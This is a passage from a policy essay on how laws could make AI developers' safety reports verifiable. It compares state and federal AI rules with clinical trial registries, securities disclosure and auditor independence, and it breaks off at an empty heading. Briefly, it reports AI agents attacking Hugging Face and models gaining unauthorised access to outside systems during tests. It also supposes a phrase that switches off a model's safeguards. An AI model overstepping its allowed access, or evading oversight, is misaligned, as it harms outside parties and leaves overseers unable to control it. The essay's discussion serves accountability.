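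New York also keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential, though the law seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts summaries sent under section 1421 of the General Business Law from public records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are not exempt, although a court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended.

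DIGIT can pass confidential reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange them through a platform financial regulators already use. Each extra copy would make it harder for a developer to give different states different accounts, but it could also be stolen. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a broadly similar law.

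### The federal framework that the public can't read

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on June 2, 2026, set up classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and directed agencies to develop a voluntary framework for reviewing them (Coleman, 2026, *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*). On August 4, White House staff went over the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

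The White House doesn't plan to publish its AI framework. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Semafor reports that the government is asking developers to submit their most powerful models, 30 days before release, for a review of cybersecurity risks.

Some critics found the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Semafor's columnist points out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and that secrecy gives people little confidence in the reviewers. The columnist still thinks the government is probably not hiding much, because it hasn't yet worked out how to test these models properly.

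The White House is sharing the framework with the companies whose models it will review and keeping it from everyone else. It has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it could have published the rules: who judges a model, what happens if the result is bad, and how long the government keeps its records. Without them, readers learn very little when a developer announces that its model has completed federal review. The White House could at least have published a salted hash of the framework, so that people could later check which version applied to a particular model.

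Federal secrecy could also affect the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If developers sign contracts with secrecy clauses to take part in the federal review, they may be able to use those clauses to withhold records from California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and Congress could override both states' laws.

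### No hash required

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) | US federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status on December 5, 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force; enforceable since August | Voluntary and unpublished |
| What the government gets without asking | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | The same | The full model report; incident reports | The model, 30 days before release |
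| What the developer must keep | Redacted text, five years | Redacted text, five years | Evaluation records, ten years | Unknown |
| Who can demand the rest | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None known |
| Hash or outside timestamp | Not required | Not required | Not required | Unknown |

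In California and New York, an official can eventually demand the hypothetical developer's paragraph but has no built-in way to tell whether the company changed 52% to 42% before then. Investigators can still catch a forger by comparing backups and emails and questioning the people who wrote the report, and an employee who lies under oath risks prison. But these methods are slow, and they work less well after four years, when staff have left and the company has replaced its computers.

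Adding one sentence to each law would solve most of this problem. It could require every redacted document to include a salted hash of the full version when published. If developers used a Merkle tree with one entry per paragraph, a court could later release a single paragraph for the public to check. Copies of the published document would establish the date of the hash.

Since 2017, the US Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person to certify a copy of electronic data by comparing its hash with the original's. In the EU, courts presume that a timestamp from an approved provider shows the correct time and that the stamped data are unaltered, unless someone proves otherwise.

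New York may not need to amend its law to require developers to publish a hash with each redacted document. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to write regulations and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. A hash requirement seems to fit that power, although a developer could challenge it in court. The rule would not stop a company from leaving an embarrassing test out of its summary. To prevent that, DIGIT would have to require developers to keep the full evaluation records, as the European Code does.

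## Clinical trial registration

If a developer leaves a test out of its report, outsiders can't easily find out that the test took place. Medicine had the same problem with whole trials. Doctors read mostly about the drug company and university trials that had gone well. Since 2000, researchers have increasingly recorded their trials in registries, which are public databases that list each trial's plan at about the time it starts. Anyone can then see if a trial's results never appear.

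### Two records of the same trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has unusually complete records of drug trials. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains that a company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to win approval. The FDA therefore knows about trials that were never published in a journal.

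In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared these files with the medical journals. They searched for a published article on each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

| The FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Not published |
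|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, but in the FDA's files only 38 of 74 (51%) were. The drugs also looked 32% more effective overall in the articles than in the FDA's full data, with a difference of up to 69% for individual drugs.

The 22 missing trials are an example of publication bias, which occurs when a study's result affects whether it is published. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had withheld these trials or the journals had rejected them.

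The 11 negative trials that appeared as positive are harder for a reader to spot. Such articles can result from outcome switching, in which researchers plan to judge a drug by one measurement, find that the drug did badly on it, and present a more favourable measurement as the main result. A useless drug with a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to work on any one measurement has a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of ten independent measurements (1 − 0.95^10).

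### How registration became normal

A 1997 US law created a registry for trials on serious or life-threatening diseases, which opened in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov. Many researchers ignored it at first. Then a series of scandals drew attention to hidden results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) recounts that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed trial results that had linked its antidepressant paroxetine to suicidal thoughts in children.

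In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group that includes the editors of leading journals, announced that its members would publish trials only if researchers had registered them in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% in five months. The editors had no legal power to require registration, but academics needed publications for their careers and companies needed articles to persuade doctors.

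In 2007 Congress required sponsors to register many trials and post summary results. The regulations that settled exactly which trials the law covered took effect only in January 2017. In February 2020 a federal court extended the reporting duty to trials from the ten years in between, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

### What a sponsor files

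The sponsor of a clinical trial is the company, university or agency that starts and controls it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) requires the sponsor to register the treatment, the design, the planned number of participants, the rules for who can take part, and the outcomes. The primary outcome is the most important measurement, such as deaths within five years. Secondary outcomes are less important, but the sponsor still has to name them in advance.

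| What the sponsor must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Register the trial | 21 days after the first participant enrols |
| Report that recruitment has stopped or the trial has reached its main endpoint | 30 days after the change |
| Update most other details | At least once a year |
| Submit results | One year after the last measurement of the primary outcome |

A sponsor that stops a trial early still has to meet the last deadline and say why it stopped. The results include how many participants started and finished, the data for every primary and secondary outcome, and tables of deaths and serious side effects.

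The sponsor also submits the full trial protocol. It may redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but not anything the regulations require it to report. A similar rule would have let the hypothetical developer keep its prompting method secret, but not redact its score of 52%.

Sponsors can change their entries, but the registry keeps every earlier version public. If a sponsor replaces its primary outcome halfway through a trial, readers can see the old outcome, the new one and the date of the change. This serves much the same purpose as a transparency log, except that readers have to trust the US government not to alter the old versions.

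### Certified delays

Results from a product still in development could help a competitor, so the law lets sponsors delay reporting them. According to the National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, the sponsor must certify that the FDA had not approved the product for any use before the trial reached its main endpoint. The sponsor must also certify that it intends to continue developing the product and is seeking approval or may seek it later.

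The results are then due 30 days after the FDA approves the product for a use that the trial studied, or 30 days after the sponsor has left its application withdrawn for 210 days. Even if neither happens, the sponsor has to submit them within two years of certifying. Since it can certify up to a year after the trial's main endpoint, it can keep the results confidential for about three years after that endpoint. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons and a new date.

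A certificate that lets a trial sponsor report results late is medicine's closest parallel to a developer withholding a test result. The public still knows that the trial took place, what it was supposed to measure and that the sponsor has permission to delay. In September 2019, outsiders could count 666 trials whose results would have been due without such a certificate (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*).

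A company testing an approved medicine for a new use can also delay reporting the results, but under a stricter condition. If it certifies a delay for one trial, it must do so for every trial of that use that its application to the FDA has to include. The company therefore can't easily publish its best trial and withhold the others.

For a trial of a medical device that the FDA has not yet approved, even the registration stays confidential until approval, unless the sponsor agrees to publish it earlier. The government holds a dated copy in the meantime. If the sponsor has to submit results before approval, the sponsor includes the registration details with them.

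A sponsor whose results are too sensitive to publish can request a waiver in "extraordinary circumstances" if secrecy is consistent with protecting public health or serves national security. If the waiver is granted, the registry notes in the trial's record that the results are missing, and the health secretary has 30 days to explain the decision to Congress. An AI law could treat the most dangerous evaluation results the same way, so the public would at least know that a result existed and who had agreed to withhold it.

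Under medicine's timetable, if the hypothetical developer finished its weapons test on March 1, 2027, it would have to report the result by March 1, 2028, or by about March 1, 2030 with a certificate. But a drug company loses this extension a month after approval, about when patients start taking the drug. AI developers often want to withhold results about models that are already on sale. By medicine's logic, a certificate would suit a model that the company uses only internally, and the certificate would lapse soon after the model's release.

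### Before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines whether trial results changed after registration began. It covers 55 heart trials of drugs and supplements, each costing over $500,000 a year and funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

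In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measurement other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials might have reported a success.

The study can't show whether registration or something else that changed around 2000 caused the drop, because every later trial had registered and no earlier one had. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether newer treatments had more often been compared with other treatments instead of a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo had hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). They could not rule out that better routine heart care had left less room for new treatments to help. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials.

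It's also unclear how much the registry constrained the researchers who ran the later trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials listed received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, and many of those probably registered after they had begun.

Antidepressants offer a second comparison. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. That is 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% comes from a slightly different count of the 2008 data.)

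Six of the other eight negative trials were never published. The remaining two were published only in a combined article, which led with a positive result and did not follow the original plan for handling patients who had dropped out. The researchers list no registry number for any of the six, whereas all 22 trials with a number reached a journal in some form. The unregistered trials were older, which may partly explain the difference. Turner and colleagues think the journals' rule and the 2007 law played a major part in the improvement, but concede that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway.

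### Discrepancies that nobody read

A registry exposes switched outcomes only if someone compares its entries with the published articles. For six weeks in late 2015, a team at Oxford did this for every trial published in five leading medical journals. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The team compared each article with the trial's protocol if they could find one from before the trial began, and with the registry entry otherwise.

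On average, each article added 5.4 outcomes without saying they were new, and the articles left out 45% of the planned secondary outcomes. More seriously, 13 trials failed to report a primary outcome at all. Some of the 58 trials had only minor lapses, and the team did not judge whether any had misled readers.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish those it accepted. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that planning outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". *JAMA* said that errors in the registry were mainly a matter for the people who run the registry. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, although the team had needed between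 one and seven hours per trial.

All five journals were listed as supporting the reporting standard that Goldacre and colleagues applied. They had required researchers to register trials, but they did not reliably check articles against the registry entries. Researchers also did not always register in advance. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) examined 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance.

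### Late results and unused fines

Outsiders can detect late results with much less work than switched outcomes. The registry gives the date each trial reached its main endpoint, and the sponsor is legally responsible for keeping that date accurate. A program can therefore list the overdue trials. DeVito and colleagues ran such a program on the whole registry on September 16, 2019.

Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%) of the 4,209 trials with results due under the 2017 regulations. They had submitted results late for 964 trials and not at all for 1,523. The share submitted on time had not improved since July 2018. Companies reported on time more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the US government had the lowest rate, at 31.4%. The researchers who compiled these figures also list every overdue trial by name on a website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker.

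Reporting was not much better in 2026. The FDA (2026) found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. The comparable figure in 2019 was 36%, but the two counts may cover different trials, and the law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA did not disclose the period it examined. On March 30, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily.

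The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, so a sponsor one year late could owe about $5.5 million. The FDA has sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA's tracking page shows no fines in the last five years. DeVito and colleagues think this lack of enforcement probably explains the poor compliance.

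Registration spread quickly once the leading journals refused to publish unregistered trials, and companies already gave the FDA complete results because they wanted to sell their drugs. Posting results on the public registry brings a sponsor no comparable reward, and the fine for not posting does little to deter sponsors because nobody imposes it.

The law also covers only some trials. By October 2020, thirty British universities had left 1,468 trials on the US registry without results, but researchers identified only four of these as breaking the US law. That count did not yet reflect the court ruling from earlier that year.

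### Trials are slow and model tests are quick

A clinical trial usually has one protocol and one responsible party, and it lasts months or years. If it is registered three weeks after the first patient enrols, most of its results are still unknown. A developer can finish a model test in an afternoon, so a registry of AI evaluations would have to receive the plan before the test began.

The low price of model tests also makes cheating easier. A drug company is unlikely to run a large trial in secret, see that it succeeded, then register it and run it again. A developer could do that with a model test for the price of the computing, unless an outsider wrote the questions after registration.

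The number of tests is another difficulty. Suppose the hypothetical developer runs 200 tests on each of 50 versions of a model as it trains. If checking each of the 10,000 results against its plan took one hour, the COMPare team's fastest time, the work would occupy one person for more than five years. Software could do most of the checking if developers filed their thresholds in a fixed format, as some proposed AI registries would have them do.

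US law exempts from registration phase 1 trials, which are small early studies mainly of safety and dosage, and small feasibility studies of medical devices. An AI registry could likewise leave out routine tests during training and cover only those that a developer cites in a safety report or uses to decide on a release. The developer would then have to say in advance which tests it will use in these ways.

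An unregistered model test is harder to notice than an unregistered trial. A trial involves patients, doctors and usually an ethics board that has read the protocol, so many people outside the sponsor know about it. But a few employees can test a model on the developer's own computers. A registry for AI would therefore need someone with access to the developer's internal logs to look for unregistered tests.

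### Who could play the journals' part

Scientific journals have little leverage over AI developers, because developers publish their safety results on their own websites. To enforce registration, someone else would have to control something developers need and refuse it to those that don't register.

Organisations that own secret benchmarks are well placed to start requiring registration, because a developer needs their cooperation to get a score on reserve prompts like those in the Gemini pilot. The owner could insist on registration before testing and publish a list of every test it ran, including those with unfavourable results. However, this would cover only that owner's tests, and a developer could choose an easier benchmark.

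Insurers and large customers have more money at stake. A bank or a government department could refuse to buy a model unless the seller had registered the tests behind its safety claims, but a customer that did this alone might lose access to a good model. The medical editors succeeded partly because they acted together, which left researchers with few other prestigious journals to publish in.

The European AI Office is the closest equivalent to the FDA because it already receives developers' model reports, although it doesn't approve models in advance as the FDA approves drugs. It could still announce that it will give little weight to favourable results from unregistered tests, which would encourage developers to register without a new law.

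Turner and colleagues recommend Registered Reports, a newer format in which a journal reviews a study's plan and makes a preliminary decision to publish before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals have adopted or offered it, although few major medical journals have. Independent evaluators such as METR could similarly agree on a test plan with a developer and commit to publishing the results whatever they are. The developer would have to give up its veto over publication before the test began, without knowing whether it would want to block the results.

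## Delayed and confidential disclosure in securities law

A company with publicly traded shares can sometimes hide the fact that it has any news at all, whereas drug sponsors can postpone publishing a result but the public knows that the trial took place. Securities law, which governs the sale and trading of shares and bonds, allows this secrecy under certain conditions because an early announcement could wreck a merger or help a hacker. It also holds the company to account afterwards. Some AI developers now come under these rules. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

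### Article 17(4)

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires companies to publish inside information about themselves as soon as possible, as the law firm Camilleri Preziosi explains in *ESMA consults on revised MAR Guidelines for delayed disclosure of inside information*. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to move the price of the company's shares or bonds significantly. Article 17(4) lets a company wait if it meets three conditions:

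1. Publishing immediately would probably harm its legitimate interests.
2. The information does not contradict its latest public statement on the same matter.
3. It can keep the information confidential.

The company decides for itself whether it meets the conditions for delaying disclosure. Once it has published the news, it must immediately tell the national regulator that it delayed and explain in writing how it met them. Some countries require the explanation only if the regulator asks.

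The company also has to record when the information first existed, when it decided to delay and when it expected to publish. The record must include who was responsible and how they protected the secret. The company must keep a separate list of everyone who had access to the information, and retain it for at least five years.

Suppose the hypothetical developer has listed its shares in Amsterdam. In April 2027 its testers find a short phrase that switches off the safeguards on its best-selling model. Large customers can cancel their contracts if the safeguards fail, so the news would probably move the share price. The repair will take three weeks, and announcing the problem before then would prompt attackers to look for the phrase.

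| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| April 6, 10 a.m. | Confirms the flaw and records the time |
| April 6, 4 p.m. | Decides to delay until April 27, writes down its reasons and lists everyone who knows |
| April 7 to 26 | Keeps checking the conditions, and publishes at once if an accurate rumour appears |
| April 27 | Publishes the news, then notifies the Dutch regulator and explains the delay |
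| Late April 2032 | May delete the list of people who knew |

If an investigator suspected in 2029 that a director had sold shares during those three weeks, they could demand the record and the list. The company wrote both, and the rules don't require a hash or an outside timestamp, so the company could have altered them. But it could not easily contradict the explanation it sent to the regulator in 2027.

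The second condition dates from June 5, 2026. Before that, a company could delay disclosure only if this was not "likely to mislead the public", according to A&L Goodbody's *EU Listing Act final amendments to the Prospectus and Market Abuse regimes*. The new test is easier to check, because anyone can look up the company's last statement. But it also gives developers that want to keep the option of delay a reason to say little about their safeguards. If the developer had announced in March that nobody could bypass its safeguards, it would have to correct this in April without waiting for the repair, although it could leave out the phrase itself.

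Under another change in June, companies have to publish only the final event in a process that unfolds in stages. In 2012 the EU's highest court had ruled, in a case about the resignation of Daimler's chief executive, that an early stage could itself be inside information. Companies then had to publish such stages or formally delay publishing them. Latham & Watkins' *EU Listing Act* discusses the new law's recitals, which justify the change on the grounds that preliminary news can mislead investors.

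According to Chambers' *Publication of draft delegated act in terms of the Listing Act*, the early stages also fall outside the delay rules, so the company no longer has to explain to the regulator why it didn't disclose them. If a developer tested a model ten times before its board cancelled the release, it would probably have to publish only the cancellation. In *EU MAR and UK MAR*, Tricot, Hutter and colleagues (2026) warn companies listed in both the EU and Britain that Britain has kept the older approach.

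A government may also want a company to stay silent. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has proposed accepting a public authority's confidentiality order as a reason for delay, according to Chambers' *ESMA consults on revised MAR Guidelines ahead of Listing Act disclosure reforms*. The Market Abuse Regulation has stricter rules for banks whose bad news could destabilise the financial system. They need the regulator's consent before they delay disclosure, and the regulator must check at least weekly that the conditions for delay still hold. Requiring consent and regular checks would be a better model for a dangerous AI finding than letting the developer decide alone.

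### Redacted contracts and confidential drafts

US companies must attach important contracts to their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's securities regulator. They may redact terms that they treat as confidential and that are not material, meaning a reasonable investor would not consider them important. The company marks each redaction with brackets and states on the contract's first page that it has removed terms.

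Until 2019, companies generally had to send the SEC the full text and ask permission to redact. Now they can redact without asking, and SEC staff can later demand the full text and the reasons for the redactions. This change moved the SEC from roughly Europe's system for AI model reports towards California's.

Redactions can hide bad news. In *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022), Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su studied US companies that asked to redact contracts. To estimate how much bad news each company was hiding, they measured short selling (bets that its share price would fall) that public information did not explain. Companies with more unexplained short selling were more likely to request redactions. Those with both unexplained short selling and redaction requests tended to perform worse later and were more prone to share price crashes.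 The measure is indirect, but the pattern was stronger where outsiders monitored managers less closely.

Investors also seem to pay less for shares in companies that keep information secret. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Audra Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson, 2016) found that nearly 40% of the US companies in its sample redacted some information when they went public. These companies sold their shares further below the price the shares reached in trading than companies that redacted nothing. An AI developer that redacts a safety report does not automatically lose money in this way.

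A company that wants to go public files a registration statement, Form S-1, and may first submit drafts to the SEC confidentially. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must publish the statement and all the drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which it presents the offer to investors. Investors can then see what changed between drafts. SpaceX filed publicly on May 20, and Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Roadshow Launches at Fixed Price* (2026) reports that its road show began on June 4, 15 days later.

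Anthropic submitted the first draft of its registration statement on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026). It published the statement on October 26, amended it on November 2 and set the share price on November 18. The SEC will also publish its staff's questions and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends, which means mid-December at the earliest.

A company that abandons its offering before filing publicly does not have to publish its drafts. OpenAI announced in June that it had submitted a draft but had not decided on timing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). No public version is known, so whatever OpenAI has told the SEC about its models remains confidential.

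### Four business days

Since December 2023, companies listed in the US have had to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must decide without unreasonable delay, but they have some room to stall because the four days start only once they have decided. They may leave out technical details whose disclosure would hinder repairs.

The company can postpone this report only if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to another 60 days, but only for national security. Any longer delay needs the SEC's approval.

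AT&T learned on April 19, 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs, which turned out to cover nearly all its mobile customers. On May 9 and again on June 5, the Justice Department approved a delay in public disclosure. AT&T reported the theft on July 12, and its report gave the dates of both approvals, so readers could see how long the company had waited and who had allowed it.

The rule would probably not cover an attack like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, even if OpenAI were publicly listed. The rule concerns harm to the reporting company's own systems and data, and that attack mainly damaged someone else's.

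Yahoo's case, which predates this rule, shows what a company risks by delaying disclosure without permission. Its security team learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen data from hundreds of millions of accounts. Yahoo told the public in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. Until then, its filings had warned only that a breach might happen. After Yahoo disclosed this breach and an earlier one, Verizon cut its purchase price by $350 million. In 2018 the SEC fined Altaba, the company left after the sale, $35 million and criticised Yahoo for not telling its auditors or outside lawyers about the breach.

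Yahoo may not have been the only company to withhold a serious attack. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that US listed companies disclosed in the first half of the 2010s with attacks that they withheld and others later discovered. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and 3.6% if the company had withheld it. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies tended to hide the more serious attacks. However, some of the larger fall may have come from investors punishing the concealment itself, and the study could not include attacks that nobody discovered.

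### The price of a false statement

Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact it had to include. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

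Investors can recover at most what they paid, which totals $81.3 billion for Anthropic's offering. The company would owe less if it proved that something other than the false statement had pushed the price down. Even so, the potential liability is far larger than the $1 million maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 also covers statements outside official filings. Investors can sue a company under it over a blog post or system card that misled the market, but they have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In 2024 a federal judge let the SEC pursue a fraud claim against the software company SolarWinds over a security statement posted on its website. The SEC dropped the case the following year.

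Saying nothing carries much less legal risk than disclosing selectively. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions. If the hypothetical developer sold shares in the US, published its score of 37.4% and left out the run that scored 52%, investors could call its report a half-truth. If it published no score, they would usually have no claim. Nasdaq requires listed companies to publish material news promptly, but shareholders generally can't sue a company for failing to do so.

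Time limits on lawsuits are a problem for sealed claims. Investors must sue within three years of the offering under Section 11, and within five years of the violation under Rule 10b-5. A false test result that a developer sealed for ten years would come out after both deadlines.

Investors also can't normally demand the company's internal documents until a judge has let their case proceed, so they first need evidence from other sources, such as employees. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. It awarded one whistleblower nearly $279 million in 2023, whereas SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward.

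Other rules protect the evidence by requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' regular reports, and auditors to keep their working papers for seven years. Anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's registration statement makes claims about both capability and safety. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the statement's risk warnings run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also discloses in the filing that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It says it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade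 oversight.

That last statement is a factual claim about an investigation, so it would be false if staff had found such evidence and could be misleading if they had hardly looked. Investors who sued over it and got past the first stage could ask for the test transcripts. Anthropic's earlier search of its transcripts had missed one of the incidents, so it would be reasonable to ask how thorough the investigation was.

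Warnings about the future are harder to challenge, but they can mislead if the harm has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as something that could happen, when it already had. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline". If Anthropic's researchers had already measured such a decline, that warning could be similarly misleading.

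Anthropic could not easily have left such dangers out of its filing, because the omission would have invited a lawsuit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, left the company over AI risk on September 8, and that its head of alignment science agreed with him the next day.

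In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz still objects that the filing plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. A filing can do this even with a record number of warnings, because a company protects itself by naming every danger it can think of but gains little legal protection by estimating how likely each one is.

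A developer can also have opposite incentives when it reports the same number to investors and to safety reviewers. In its filing, Anthropic describes its models as writing "a large and growing share" of its code, which investors will probably take as good news. In its August risk report, the company had an interest in reporting a smaller effect, because a doubling of research speed would have been a warning sign. If a developer had to commit to one figure for both audiences, it could not give investors a higher figure than it gave safety reviewers.

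Prosecutors have already treated an inflated capability claim as fraud. In 2025 the SEC and the Justice Department charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising over $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. They allege that workers in call centres made the purchases by hand. Records of what the software did could settle a claim like that, but a court would have no comparable evidence for checking a warning about human extinction.

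### Dangers that barely move the share price

Securities disclosure laws protect people who buy and sell securities, so a grave danger to everyone else may have little bearing on what a company must disclose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how Anthropic's products could harm the public. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harms to the public.

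A risk can matter far more to the public than to shareholders. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills 100,000 people and bankrupts the company. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so their expected loss is at most 0.1% of the share price, less than many shares move in an ordinary day. The expected number of deaths is 100. American courts weigh the size of an event as well as its probability, so a judge might still find this risk material. Materiality would be harder to show under the European test, which requires a significant effect on the price.

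A dangerous ability may raise a developer's share price, and investors who made money would have no loss to sue over. A model that can break into computer networks is also valuable to people who defend them, and a high score on a biological weapons test may suggest that the model is good at biology in general.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses on December 5. Anthropic had set its share price 17 days earlier, and it has not published when it discovered them. A company covered by Article 17(4) that delayed such news would have had to record when the information first existed, but only if the discovery was likely to move its own share price significantly. The danger to other people's encrypted data would not have triggered the duty.

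An AI law could keep securities law's disclosure system but require a developer to report any result that crosses a published danger threshold, whatever the effect on its shares. It could allow delay only with an official's written approval and a fixed end date. Victims or a public authority would also need the right to sue, because a shareholder lawsuit compensates only shareholders.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

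Securities law relies on outside accountants to check companies' accounts, but the companies pay those accountants. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts that Andersen's audits had not exposed.

Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, required the partners in charge of an audit to change every five years, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. EU law goes further and generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions, but under both sets of rules the audited company still pays the auditor.

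Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in a two-year experiment on pollution audits of 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

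A regulator could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning an evaluator to each model. It could ask a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of the tests. Assignment would also make evaluators less dependent on developers for access, since even METR, which Anthropic does not pay, needs the developer's permission to examine a model. But few evaluators have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked at the companies they would be judging. Random assignment can't do much about those ties until there are more evaluators to choose from.

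## Arms control data exchanges and cryptographic escrow

Nobody can assign an auditor to a nuclear power, as a regulator could to an AI developer, so the United States and Russia inspected each other. Under the New START treaty, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until February 2026, each gave the other a detailed inventory that the public never saw and let the other's inspectors compare it with real missiles. They didn't need hashes because each held a dated copy of the other's figures. Researchers have since worked out how a country could commit to such an inventory before it trusts anyone enough to share it.

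### What each side told the other

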